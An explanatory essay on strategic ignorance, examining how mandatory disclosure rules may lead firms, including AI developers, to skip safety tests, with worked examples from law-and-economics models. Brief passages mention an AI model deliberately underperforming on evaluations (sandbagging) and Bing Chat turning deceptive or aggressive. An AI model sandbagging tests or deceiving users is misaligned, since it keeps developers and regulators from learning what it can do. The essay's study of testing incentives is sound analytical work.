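# Strategic ignorance: when disclosure rules discourage firms, including AI developers, from testing safety

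## What is strategic ignorance, and why might a firm prefer not to test?

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to obtain information because having it would be a disadvantage. Economists and legal scholars have studied it mainly in connection with disclosure rules, which require sellers or manufacturers to reveal what they know about their products. They worry that a firm that must publish what it learns about its product's dangers may choose not to investigate them. The same worry now applies to AI developers, because they test their own models for danger and lawmakers have begun to require them to publish what they find.

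*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who has lived in her house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. She could hire a surveyor to find out. The survey would be useful to the next owner either way, because finding water would allow someone to repair the damage and prevent more of it, while finding none would show that the ground could support an office building. But if the law requires her to show buyers any survey she has and doesn't require her to get one, she sells the house without a survey.

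Suppose a dry house is worth $400,000 and a wet one $300,000, and the owner thinks there is a 70 percent chance that hers has water. If she orders a survey and must disclose the result, she can expect to get $330,000, less the surveyor's fee. If she doesn't, her house is sold alongside many other unsurveyed houses, most of whose owners have no particular reason to suspect water. If buyers pay $370,000 for such houses, she is $40,000 better off not knowing, and the buyer may unknowingly move into a wet house. Early repairs would raise the price of a house with a known problem, but they would have to add more than about $57,000 for the survey to pay for itself.

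American courts impose roughly this kind of duty. In a 1974 New Jersey case that Bar-Gill and Porat cite, the court held that sellers must disclose hidden defects "if those conditions were known to them". It is hard for anyone else to prove that an owner suspected a defect, but a surveyor's report is dated, written evidence of what the owner was told.

Sociologists use the phrase more broadly. McGoey (2012), in *The logic of strategic ignorance*, treats ignorance as an asset that helps institutions command resources and deny liability after a crisis. Her example is the American drug regulator's licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. She told New Humanist that she means "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. That would cover an executive who claims he knew nothing, whether or not that is true. In the narrower economic sense, the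 firm really does not know, but it could have found out and chose not to.

### Why a test result may be missing

A firm's ignorance is strategic only when it skips a test because of what would follow from knowing the result. A lack of available test results is not enough to show this, since the firm may have run the test and withheld the result, or skipped it because testing was slow or expensive.

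Hiding a test result is a more familiar offence than avoiding the test, and it is the subject of much of the complaint about secrecy in AI. After Microsoft launched its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes turned deceptive or aggressive, and Microsoft never published a report on the episode, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Outsiders can't tell from this how hard Microsoft looked into the matter privately. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress tests that show weak safeguards. A duty to disclose applies directly to such cases because a firm that hides a report breaks the law, but it doesn't cover a firm that never commissioned one.

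Expense is harder to separate from strategy as a reason not to test. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research on people who avoid information, counts a case as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would avoid it even if it were free. In its example, a patient who declines an expensive medical test may want to save money, may not want to know the result, or both, and may use the price as an excuse. Experiments can sometimes separate these motives. In one that the review describes, researchers offered people tests for two herpes viruses. Five percent gave up a $10 payment to avoid learning the result for one virus, and 16 percent did so for the other, which most participants thought more serious. Saving money can't explain these refusals, because refusing meant losing $10.

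Those participants were presumably avoiding dread. A firm has other reasons, which fit standard economic theory better. Golman and colleagues note that in this theory, nobody should actively avoid valid information unless ignorance gives them a strategic advantage, since they can always ignore what they learn. A firm can have that advantage because its customers, regulators and opponents in court react to what it knows.

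For a firm, though, asking whether it would still skip a free test is a little too strict. Suppose a test costs $1 million to run and would save the firm $1.5 million by catching faults early, but publishing the result would bring an expected loss of $1 million. The firm would run the test if it were free or if publication did no harm. With both costs it doesn't, so the duty to publish has made the difference even though the firm would have run a free test. It seems better to ask whether the firm would have tested without a duty to publish. Outsiders can rarely answer that, and the firm can always say it skipped the test because of the $1 million cost of running it.

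### Why silence doesn't give a firm away

Mandatory disclosure requires a firm to reveal what it knows, whether good or bad. Voluntary disclosure lets a firm withhold what it knows but not lie about it. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that the voluntary rule turns into the mandatory one if a buyer may ask "did you investigate and get bad news?" and the seller must answer truthfully. Neither rule requires a firm to find anything out, which would take a separate legal duty to test.

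In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, firms can't profit from keeping bad news quiet when disclosure is voluntary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. He may leave the box unlabelled, but any label must be true.

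Suppose buyers start by paying for 50 apples, the average, whenever a box has no label. Every seller with more than 50 then does better to label his box. The unlabelled boxes now hold 0 to 50, so buyers pay for only 25, and the sellers with 26 or more start labelling too. The average drops to about 12, then 6, then 3, until only the seller with an empty box has nothing to gain from a label. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so all but the worst firms disclose voluntarily. Grossman's own argument reaches the same result in one step. A seller with three apples could have written "at least three", so a box with no label must have none.

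In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. If markets worked like this, a disclosure law would add nothing to a law against lying.

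Unravelling depends heavily on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. In Milgrom's model, buyers can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that someone might study a salesman whose stock of data buyers cannot verify, but did not do so himself. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why company managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price. His explanation, as later economists summarise it, is that outsiders cannot be sure the manager has anything to release. Someone with bad evidence can pretend to have none, and someone with none cannot prove it, according to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019). Unravelling can also stop because disclosure itself costs money, according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution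 of Asymmetric Information* (2026), but Dye's explanation is the one relevant to testing.

Suppose that half the apple sellers never counted, and buyers can't tell which half. An unlabelled box may come from a seller who counted and was disappointed, or from one who doesn't know what is inside. The price of an unlabelled box now stops falling at the price of about 41 apples. Sellers who counted more than 41 label their boxes, and those who counted 41 or fewer say nothing. The uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average and the concealed ones about 20, so an unlabelled box holds about 41 on average. A seller who counted five apples therefore gets the price of 41, because buyers can't distinguish him from sellers who honestly don't know.

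If a law requires every seller who has counted their apples to put the number on the box, the unlabelled boxes are all uncounted. Buyers then pay for 50 apples instead of 41 when they buy an unlabelled box, at least as long as the same sellers go on counting. Sellers who expect a low count now have more reason not to count, because an unlabelled box sells for more and they can no longer count first and then decide whether to disclose. The house owner is in this position. Economists' models disagree about whether this effect pushes testing below what would be good for everyone.

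### What an AI developer would be testing for

The developer of a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots like ChatGPT, often knows less about its product than someone who has owned a house for ten years knows about what is under the floor. Companies train these models on huge quantities of data and do not design their abilities one by one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, observe that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. Every developer therefore starts out ignorant and has to work to learn what its model can do.

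The central tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe the usual procedure. Evaluators first identify how the model could cause harm. To avoid running the dangerous task itself, they then design proxy tasks that any model capable of it would also be able to do. Next they try to get the model to perform these proxy tasks. If it succeeds, the developer should act, for example by holding back the release or stopping further training until it has dealt with the risk. Some evaluations are "human uplift" studies, which measure how much the model helps people carry out a harmful task.

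Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, for instance by training it further or by using a version without safety training. If testers make only a half-hearted effort, a dangerous model can score as low as a harmless one. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes another possible cause of a low score: the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer misled by sandbagging did not choose to be ignorant of what its model can do.

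Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its faults. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The three that Barnett and Thiergart discuss are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

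These documents give outsiders an incomplete view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, notes that some developers are highly transparent, but that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and evaluate most advanced models, especially those used only internally. It adds that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. A gap in a system card could therefore mean that the developer concealed a result, lacked time to run a test, or preferred not to run it.

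A developer might prefer not to run a safety test because a bad result can hurt its business. Customers may go elsewhere. The developer's own safety framework may require it to delay release or stop training while competitors carry on. Before it can proceed, it may have to build safeguards, which take staff and can make the product less useful to legitimate customers. If someone is later harmed, their lawyers may use the result to argue that the company knew of the danger. A regulator who reads the result may impose conditions on the model or ask legislators for stricter rules.

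## When does a duty to disclose make a firm test less?

In all the main economic models, a duty to disclose makes testing less profitable, because a firm that tests can no longer hide a bad result. Economists disagree about whether that matters, since a skipped test might have cost more than it was worth to anyone. The effect is easiest to see when testing is free, as one early model assumed.

### When testing is free

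Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who are better able than consumers to test a product's quality. They found that, paradoxically, these sellers will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

Suppose that Grossman's apple sellers can count their apples for free, that buyers know this, and that sellers may keep their counts to themselves. Counting can then only help a seller, because he can leave the box unlabelled if the number is low. Buyers can work this out, so they don't believe a seller who says he hasn't counted, and the market unravels completely.

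If the law instead requires every seller who has counted his apples to label his box, buyers pay the price of 50 apples, the average, for a box with no label. A seller who counts gets the price of the number he finds, which is also 50 on average. He gains nothing by counting, and if he dislikes risk he would rather not count. Without the law, buyers would not have believed that he hadn't counted.

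Matthews and Postlewaite also asked whether consumers want to know a product's quality when they buy it. If firms have already made the goods by the time anyone can test them, testing may change only the prices, with good units selling for more and bad ones for less. Whether buyers like this depends on whether they need money more when the product is bad or when it is good. Someone whose new heater turns out to be bad needs money for repairs, so it helps him to have paid less for it. Someone whose new camper van turns out to be good may want money to travel in it, and would rather have paid the same price whatever the quality. Matthews and Postlewaite concluded that firms and consumers agree on whether they prefer a market with informed buyers, as long as changes in income have little effect on what people buy.

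Safety tests are rarely free, and they usually affect more than prices, because someone who learns that a product is dangerous can decide not to buy it.

### When testing costs money

If tests cost money, some firms won't test because it isn't worth the expense. Firms with bad results can hide among them, so unravelling stops partway, as in Dye's explanation. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman suggested informally in 1978 that people acquire more information when they don't have to disclose it. The economist Joseph Farrell made the same observation in *Voluntary disclosure* (1985), a paper on the limits of unravelling.

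But more information is not always better. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguished information that can raise an item's value from what he called mere foreknowledge, which tells the owner what the item is worth but changes nothing else. He concluded that sellers who are allowed to keep quiet spend too much on acquiring information, and that society is better off requiring them to disclose it.

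The house that may have water under it shows how this happens, again with invented numbers. Suppose this time the owner knows no more than her buyers, and everyone thinks there is an even chance of water. A dry house is still worth $400,000 and a wet one $300,000, but a buyer who knows the house is dry can also build on the land, which adds $20,000 after building costs. A survey then has a social value of $10,000, since it leads to that gain half the time.

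If the owner must disclose the survey, she sells for $420,000 or $300,000, which averages $360,000. Without a survey she would get $350,000. The survey is therefore worth $10,000 to her as well, so she orders one only if the fee is less than that, which is also the best decision for everyone.

She has much more to gain from a survey if she can keep a bad result to herself. Half the time she sells for $420,000 instead of $350,000, and the other half she says nothing and still gets $350,000. That raises her expected price by $35,000, so a survey costing $25,000 seems worth buying, although it brings society only $10,000. Other owners do the same, and buyers start to take silence as a sign of water. In the end every owner pays $25,000 for a survey and sells for $360,000 on average, which leaves her with $335,000 instead of the $350,000 she would have had if nobody had surveyed. If the buyer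 could not build on the land, the survey would only reveal early what the buyer would learn anyway, and the whole fee would be wasted, yet owners would still pay it.

Shavell concluded that buyers, by contrast, may need to be free to keep silent about what they find if they are to gather information that society wants. Suppose a mining company pays to survey a farmer's land and finds copper. If it had to tell the farmer before buying, he would raise his price to match, and the company would lose the cost of the survey. Knowing this, it wouldn't survey the land, and the copper would stay in the ground.

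In Shavell's model, disclosure laws for sellers are little cause for worry. Sellers who must disclose test less than sellers who can keep quiet, but the tests they skip are the ones not worth running. This conclusion depends on the seller initially knowing no more than the buyers and selling the product for its full value to the buyer.

### What a test is worth to a firm that must publish it

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010, journal version 2012) analyzes how a duty to disclose affects a manufacturer with many customers who value its product differently, most of whom pay less than it is worth to them. Polinsky and Shavell note that earlier writers, including Farrell and Shavell himself, had observed that such a duty weakens the incentive to gather information. Those writers had not shown that the extra information gathered under a voluntary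 rule could leave society better off, which is not obvious because firms would publish only favorable findings.

In their model, many firms each sell a different product. Each product causes its buyers an average harm, h. Initially, nobody knows h, not even the firm, but everyone knows how likely each value of h is, and therefore its expected value, E(h). A firm can pay for a test that reveals its h, and the test costs some firms more than others. A firm that has tested can prove its result, for example by having an independent body vouch for it, but a firm that hasn't tested can't prove that it hasn't. Customers buy if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect from it.

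Polinsky and Shavell start with firms that owe no compensation for harm, because liability changes the analysis. They also assume that the state can at least sometimes discover that a firm withheld a result it should have published. A government can do this by issuing subpoenas and making people testify under oath, but private auditors could not do it reliably.

The example below uses a profit formula from their paper, but the numbers and the results are a new calculation and not theirs. Suppose each firm has customers who value its product at anything from $0 to $10, with 1,000 customers for every dollar of that range, and suppose the product costs nothing to make. If customers expect harm of h dollars and the price is p, then 10 − h − p thousand of them buy. The firm earns most by setting p at half of 10 − h, and its profit in thousands of dollars is

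profit(h) = (10 − h)² / 4

Harm is equally likely to be $0 or $6, so the average is $3. The cost of a test varies evenly across firms from $0 to $20,000.

Under mandatory disclosure, customers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they expect the average harm of $3. The untested firm charges $3.50, sells 3,500 copies and earns $12,250. A firm that tests earns $25,000 if it can announce that its product is harmless, and $4,000 if it has to announce harm of $6. Its average is $14,500, which is $2,250 more than it would earn untested. Polinsky and Shavell write this private value of information, before the cost of the test, as

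value of a test under mandatory disclosure = E[profit(h)] − profit(E[h])

In words, this is the average of the profits at each level of harm, minus the profit at the average level of harm.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that this value is always positive, even though good and bad news might be expected to cancel out. They imagine a firm that tests but keeps selling the same number of copies whatever it finds. In the example, that firm would still sell 3,500 copies, at $6.50 each if the product is harmless and $0.50 if it is harmful. It would earn $22,750 or $1,750, which averages $12,250, exactly what it earned without testing. But the firm can earn $2,250 more in either case by changing how much it sells. With a harmless product it would charge $5 and sell 5,000 copies, and with a harmful one it would charge $2 and sell 2,000. A test therefore has some value even to a firm that must publish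 whatever it finds, because the result helps it choose its price and how much to sell. The homeowner could not adjust in this way, having only one house to sell.

A disclosure duty therefore reduces testing without ending it. In the example, about 11 percent of firms can test for less than $2,250, and they still do so.

### What a test is worth to a firm that can keep quiet

Under voluntary disclosure, customers facing a silent firm don't know whether it skipped the test or disliked the result. They settle on some estimate of the harm, here called z, that allows for both. A firm that has tested publishes the result if h is below z, because the truth is then better than what customers would otherwise assume. If h is above z, it says nothing and earns the same as an untested firm. The test pays off only when the result is good:

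value of a test under voluntary disclosure = the average of profit(h) − profit(z), counting any h above z as a gain of zero

Finding z is hard because customers' suspicion depends on how many silent firms have tested and are hiding something, while the number of firms that test depends on how suspicious customers are. Polinsky and Shavell prove that at least one value of z always fits both conditions. In the example, the only such value is about $3.70. Out of 1,000 firms, about 377 then test, and about 188 of these find no harm and publish. Another 188 find harm of $6 and keep quiet, and they benefit because customers can't tell them from the 623 that never tested. The average harm among these 811 silent firms is about $3.70, which matches customers' estimate.

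A silent firm charges about $3.15 and earns about $9,940. A firm that tests earns $25,000 half the time and $9,940 the other half, or about $17,470 on average. The test is worth the difference, about $7,530, which is more than three times its value under mandatory disclosure.

Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons why the value of testing is always higher under the voluntary rule. A firm that tests can hide a bad result and avoid the low profit that goes with announcing it, which in the example raises the average profit of a firm that tests by about $2,970. A firm that doesn't test earns about $2,310 less than it would under mandatory disclosure, because customers suspect it of hiding something. Both effects widen the gap in profit between testing and not testing, so a disclosure law discourages testing both by making firms that test reveal bad results and by clearing untested firms of suspicion.

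The same trade-off arises when two parties negotiate a contract. *Exposure to the unexpected*, a study of how such parties cope with surprises, finds that mandatory disclosure makes the party who could gather useful information "less keen" to do so, because it has fewer options for using what it learns. That party may also be afraid to mention something it discovers after signing, because it often can't prove that it didn't know beforehand. A manufacturer that finds a fault after its product has gone on sale could be in a similar position.

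### Which rule leaves people better off

Economists usually judge such rules by total welfare, which Polinsky and Shavell define as the value customers get from the products, minus the harm they suffer and the cost of production and testing. This equals firms' profits plus customers' gains. The table gives the figures for the worked example, with dollar amounts rounded to the nearest $10.

| | Firms must publish | Firms may keep quiet |
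|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm, before its cost | $2,250 | $7,530 |
| Firms that test, out of 1,000 | 112 | 377 |
| Published results showing no harm | 56 | 188 |
| Published results showing harm | 56 | 0 |
| Spending on tests, per firm | $130 | $1,420 |
| Profit per firm, after paying for tests | $12,380 | $11,350 |
| Customers' gain, per firm | $6,250 | $6,390 |
| Total welfare, per firm | $18,630 | $17,740 |

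Mandatory disclosure does better here even though it cuts testing by 70 percent. Setting aside the cost of testing, the voluntary rule would do slightly better, because more customers would learn that a product is harmless and buy it. But firms that can withhold results spend about eleven times as much on tests, and much of that money is wasted. A published result is worth $3,375 on average to a firm and its customers combined. The disclosure duty stops about 264 firms in every 1,000 from testing. For 208 of them, the test would have cost more than $3,375, so only 56 skip a test that would have been worth the money.

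Firms themselves lose from being free to hide bad results. Each firm would like to be able to hide its own, but when all of them can, customers mark down every silent firm. The average firm then earns about $1,000 less than it would under a disclosure law, so an industry with these numbers ought to ask for one.

Customers do slightly better on average under the voluntary rule, but some do much worse. Buyers of the 188 products whose makers found harm and said nothing pay $3.15 expecting about $3.70 of harm, but suffer $6. Together they lose about $2,290 per product, whereas customers who knew the truth would have gained $2,000. Total welfare counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar of injury avoided, so it gives this loss no extra weight. Someone who thinks people should not unknowingly buy dangerous products has a reason, not reflected in the totals, to prefer mandatory disclosure.

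The ranking changes if every test costs $3,000 and everything else stays the same. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth only $2,250 to a firm, so no firm tests, and welfare is $18,375 per firm. Under voluntary disclosure, every firm tests. Even if customers thought that no firms were testing, a firm could gain $6,375 by testing, and a silent firm loses more as more firms test. Firms with harmless products publish their results, and customers correctly assume that every silent firm has a harmful product. Unravelling is now complete, although no firm has published a bad result. Welfare per firm is $21,750 before the cost of testing and $18,750 after, which is $375 more than under mandatory disclosure.

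The difference comes from who benefits from a test. A published result is worth $3,375 to a firm and its customers together, but only $2,250 to the firm, so a firm that must publish won't pay $3,000 for the test. A firm that can withhold the result has an additional motive to test. That motive is much stronger than is needed to make the firm test, but here the test is worth its price. In the earlier case, the same motive led firms to pay up to $7,530.

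Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with two examples. In both, nine out of ten customers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7, harm is either 4 or 6, and half the firms can test for 0.2 and the other half for 1. When there is an 80 percent chance that harm is 4, the 0.2 test is worth running whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary, so mandatory disclosure doesn't reduce testing, but it does get the bad results published. Under the voluntary rule, firms that find a harm of 6 stay silent, and customers who value the product at 5 still buy it because they estimate the harm from a silent firm's product at only 4.67. Welfare is 0.79 under mandatory disclosure and 0.70 under voluntary disclosure.

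If the chance of low harm falls to 25 percent, a test is worth 0.175 to a firm that must publish the result. This is just under the 0.2 that the cheaper tests cost, so no firm tests. If firms can withhold results, a test is worth 0.218, and the half of firms with the cheaper tests run them. When these firms find that harm is 4, they publish, and customers who would otherwise have stayed away buy the product and benefit. Welfare is 0.163 under voluntary disclosure and 0.15 under mandatory disclosure. The difference is small, but it shows that forcing firms to disclose can reduce welfare.

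The harm from a disclosure duty depends on how many firms have testing costs between the two private values, and on whether their tests would have been worth the money. Firms whose tests are very cheap or very expensive make the same decision about testing under either rule, although the duty makes those with cheap tests publish bad results they would otherwise hide. Polinsky and Shavell say they could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. A legislator would need to know what tests cost across an industry, how customers' valuations vary and how suspicious customers are of silent firms, and is unlikely to have good figures for all of these before passing a law.

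### Why Shavell's two models disagree

In Shavell's 1994 paper, mandatory disclosure is the best rule for sellers. In a later paper he co-wrote, either rule can be better. The results differ because of how much of a test's benefit the seller keeps.

In the 1994 model, the seller has one thing to sell and gets its full expected value. If a survey makes a house worth $20,000 more to its buyer, the price rises by $20,000. Under mandatory disclosure, the private value of a survey therefore equals its social value, and the owner tests exactly when she should. Voluntary disclosure adds a reason to test that is unrelated to the survey's social value, so it can only lead to wasteful testing.

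A manufacturer can't charge each customer the most that customer would pay, so when it lowers the price of a product found harmful, or sells more of one found harmless, customers get part of the gain. Polinsky and Shavell show that if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, as in the worked example, the firm's private value under mandatory disclosure is exactly half the social value. They calculate social value as if products sold at cost, which gives $4,500 for society and $2,250 for the firm in the example. At the prices firms really charge, the social value is the $3,375 used above, which is still more than the firm gets. Firms that must disclose will then test too little. Being able to hide bad results gives them an extra motive to test, which can bring testing closer to the right amount. Polinsky and Shavell describe voluntary disclosure as an implicit correction for the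 shortfall.

The extra motive to test under a voluntary rule is a clumsy correction, because its size is unrelated to the size of the shortfall in testing. Sometimes there is no shortfall. In a variant of Polinsky and Shavell's example, a test is worth 0.22 to a firm that must publish the result but only 0.18 to society. Knowing the exact harm lets the firm raise its price to the customers who value the product most, and part of that profit is value those customers would otherwise have kept. This firm would test too much under mandatory disclosure and even more under the voluntary rule. Polinsky and Shavell expect too little testing under mandatory disclosure to be more common, because firms can rarely capture everything their customers gain.

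A duty to disclose discourages testing in both models, but only the later one gives a reason to regret this. That reason is strongest when a test benefits customers far more than it benefits the firm. Safety tests may often be like this, because a customer who avoids an injury gains a great deal, while the firm that warned him may lose the sale.

### What a perfect regulator could do

Polinsky and Shavell note that the difficulty would disappear "if the government could perfectly regulate the acquisition of information about product risk". Firms would then have to run every test worth running, and a duty to publish the results could not discourage them. But regulators, they say, don't know enough to do this. In particular, a regulator usually can't see what a test would cost a given firm.

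When testing costs in the worked example vary from nothing to $20,000, a regulator who knew each firm's cost could order a test only where it cost less than $3,375. If disclosure were also mandatory, this would raise welfare from about $18,630 to $18,660 per firm, too little to justify the effort. A regulator who couldn't tell the firms apart and ordered all of them to test would cut welfare to $11,750, because the average test costs $10,000. When every test costs $3,000, the regulator doesn't need to tell firms apart. Ordering all of them to test and publish gives $18,750, the same as voluntary disclosure, and customers see the bad results as well as the good ones.

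Existing rules are much narrower than this ideal. Polinsky and Shavell mention American regulations that require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but they don't have to find out whether the smoke is poisonous. A mattress maker with a duty to disclose would have to publish any study it had of the smoke, and would still have the same reason not to commission one.

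## Which assumptions strengthen, weaken or reverse the result?

Polinsky and Shavell leave out any suspicions a firm has about its product's safety before testing it. A mattress maker, for example, probably has some idea whether the smoke from its mattresses is poisonous. They also assume that the firm sets its price without bargaining, that rivals have no use for a published result, and that a bad result harms the firm only by reducing sales. AI developers may differ on each of these points, and some of the differences determine whether a disclosure duty discourages testing at all.

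### When the firm already suspects a problem

In Bar-Gill and Porat's model, each homeowner has a private estimate of the chance that there is water under her house. She can't prove this estimate, so buyers offer the same price for every unsurveyed house. Bar-Gill and Porat separate the improvement case, where only good news is useful because it lets a buyer build on the land, from the remediation case, where only bad news is useful because it lets a buyer make repairs.

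In this example with invented numbers, 100 owners must disclose any survey they have. Fifty are confident and see a 5 percent chance of water, 45 are unsure and see a 40 percent chance, and five are worried and see an 80 percent chance. A dry house is worth $400,000 and a wet one $300,000, as before. Knowing that a house is dry adds $20,000 to its value in the improvement case, and knowing that it is wet adds $20,000 in the remediation case. A survey costs $14,000, so it is worth ordering only if the combined benefit to everyone is greater than that.

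| Case | Owner | Value of a survey to everyone | Value to the owner | Does she survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Confident | $19,000 | $94,000 | Yes |
| Improvement | Unsure | $12,000 | $52,000 | Yes, wastefully |
| Improvement | Worried | $4,000 | $4,000 | No |
| Remediation | Confident | $1,000 | $40,000 | Yes, wastefully |
| Remediation | Unsure | $8,000 | $12,000 | No |
| Remediation | Worried | $16,000 | −$20,000 | No, though she should |

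In the remediation case, the unsurveyed houses belong to the unsure and worried owners and sell for $356,000, the average value of these houses. A worried owner who orders a survey can expect only $336,000, even though buyers will pay extra for the chance to make repairs, so she skips the survey and buyers think her house is better than it probably is. A confident owner pays for a survey to get her house out of the $356,000 group, although the survey is almost useless to anyone. The duty to disclose thus produces 50 surveys, but none on the five houses that most need one.

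Shavell found that mandatory disclosure makes sellers test exactly when they should. Bar-Gill and Porat show that this fails once sellers have private suspicions. In their basic model, mandatory disclosure is still better than voluntary disclosure, even though more owners order surveys when they are allowed to hide the results. In the remediation case the extra surveys achieve nothing, because an owner who finds water keeps quiet and nobody makes the repairs.

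Bar-Gill and Porat then relax the basic model in three ways, each of which can make the voluntary rule better. First, surveys may cost some owners more than others. Some good houses then go unsurveyed because of the price, and buyers can't tell them apart from the unsurveyed houses of worried owners. The voluntary rule gives these worried owners more reason to survey. Second, buyers may be able to act without a survey, for instance by treating a whole house for termites when the seller's silence looks suspicious. Third, an owner who goes on living in the house can use a survey to make repairs for her own benefit before she sells.

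An AI developer's situation is closer to the remediation case. A dangerous-capability evaluation is useful mainly when it finds something the developer can act on. Developers also have some evidence of danger before they test, such as how their previous model performed. If they behaved like these homeowners, the developers with the most reason to worry would test least.

It is harder for a developer to pass for a safer one, though, because there are only a few leading AI developers, compared with many house sellers, and a model's scores on ordinary tests of programming or biology give outsiders some idea of what else it can do. Buyers' expectations matter too. With the same numbers as in the remediation case, suppose buyers expect every owner to survey. They then assume that any unsurveyed house belongs to a worried owner, and pay only $320,000 for it. Now even a worried owner gains $16,000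 from a $14,000 survey, so everyone surveys, as buyers expected. Bar-Gill and Porat note that their model can have more than one stable outcome of this kind. A developer that skipped a test which all its rivals publish would look bad, but nobody expects a test for a danger that no developer has yet looked for.

### When the customer can bargain

Shavell assumed that the seller gets the full value of what she sells. Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, let the two sides bargain instead, a mechanism he had set out in a discussion paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem* (Schweizer, 2013). By the time the parties negotiate, one of them has already paid for the test and can't get the money back. If that party must disclose the result, both sides know the same facts and share whatever the deal is worth.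 Suppose a survey adds $10,000 to the value of a sale and the buyer can bargain for half of that. The seller gets only $5,000, so she won't pay $8,000 for the survey, even though it adds more value than it costs.

Under mandatory disclosure, then, a party with less than full bargaining power tests too little. The effect of the voluntary rule depends on whom the information concerns. Schweizer's clearest results are for deals that are not worth making without a test because their expected cost exceeds their expected benefit.

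In one of these situations, the test reveals what the deal is worth to the party that tests, as when a mining company surveys a farmer's land for copper. Schweizer finds that the company has more reason to survey if it may keep the findings to itself, though still no more than would be good for everyone, so the usual result holds and the voluntary rule is better.

The result reverses if the test reveals only what the deal is worth to the other side. Suppose a hospital would refuse to buy an untested medical device. If the maker must disclose test results, it sells nothing without testing, so even a modest share of the gain from a good result leaves it better off. If the maker may keep quiet, staying silent is no worse than selling nothing and may be slightly better, because the hospital can't be sure what the silence means. Schweizer proves that the incentive to test is then no stronger under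 the voluntary rule than under the mandatory one, and can be weaker. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, by contrast, customers' suspicion makes silence less profitable under the voluntary rule, which can't happen to a firm that would sell nothing untested anyway.

A government department or bank that won't use an AI model without seeing its safety tests is in the hospital's position, and a developer that depends on such customers gains nothing by staying ignorant. Chatbot subscribers are unlikely to insist on seeing the tests, so a developer can sell to them without testing, and staying ignorant can be profitable.

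### When the state catches only some firms

Disclosure laws need enforcement. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, studied a firm, such as a drug company, that can choose whether to test its product and can hide the results. The test can show that the product is safe, show that it has side effects, or be inconclusive. If the firm publishes nothing, inspectors look for side effects themselves. If they find any, they also learn whether the firm already knew, and fine it if it did.

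Inspections make it riskier to hide a bad result, as intended. They also make customers trust a silent firm's product more, because customers know that inspectors have looked and found nothing. Dahm and colleagues call this the confidence effect. The better the inspectors are, the more an untested product benefits from this trust, and the less its maker gains by testing. Stricter enforcement therefore makes firms more honest about the tests they run, but leads them to run fewer.

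When enforcement is too weak to stop firms hiding test results, raising either the fine or the chance of detection discourages testing, because only a firm that has tested has results to hide. Once enforcement is strict enough to make firms honest, they never pay the fine, so raising it further has no effect on testing. A higher chance of detection still reduces the incentive to test, as long as profits rise more than in proportion to customers' confidence in the product.

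Dahm and colleagues give an example with two patients and a drug that has a 40 percent chance of being safe. A test costs the company nothing and has a 60 percent chance of showing whether the drug is safe. Each sale earns the company 500 and gives the patient a benefit of 500, but side effects would mean a loss of 900 for one patient and 1,400 for the other. Neither patient will buy the drug knowing only that it has a 40 percent chance of being safe.

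| Chance that inspectors spot a harmful drug | Who buys when there is no news | Does the company test? | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Neither patient | Yes | 480 |
| 9% | Neither patient | Yes | 439 |
| 34% | The patient with less to lose | Yes | 505 |
| 63% | Both patients | No | 451 |

With moderate inspections, one of the two patients trusts the drug unless someone reports side effects. The company still tests, because it needs a good result to win over the other patient. With thorough inspections, both patients buy when there is no news, so a test could only lose sales and the company stops testing. Welfare is then lower than with no enforcement, partly because inspections cost money. When Dahm and colleagues add a second market under the same inspectors, raising the chance of detection from 34 to 36 percent stops testing there, and total welfare in the two markets falls from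 1,227 to 933.

The drop is sharp because each patient in the example either buys or doesn't, so a small increase in trust can change the outcome abruptly. With many customers, the change would be more gradual. Dahm and colleagues also say that enforcing disclosure often improves welfare in the examples they explored. They argue against assuming that the strictest enforcement is always best.

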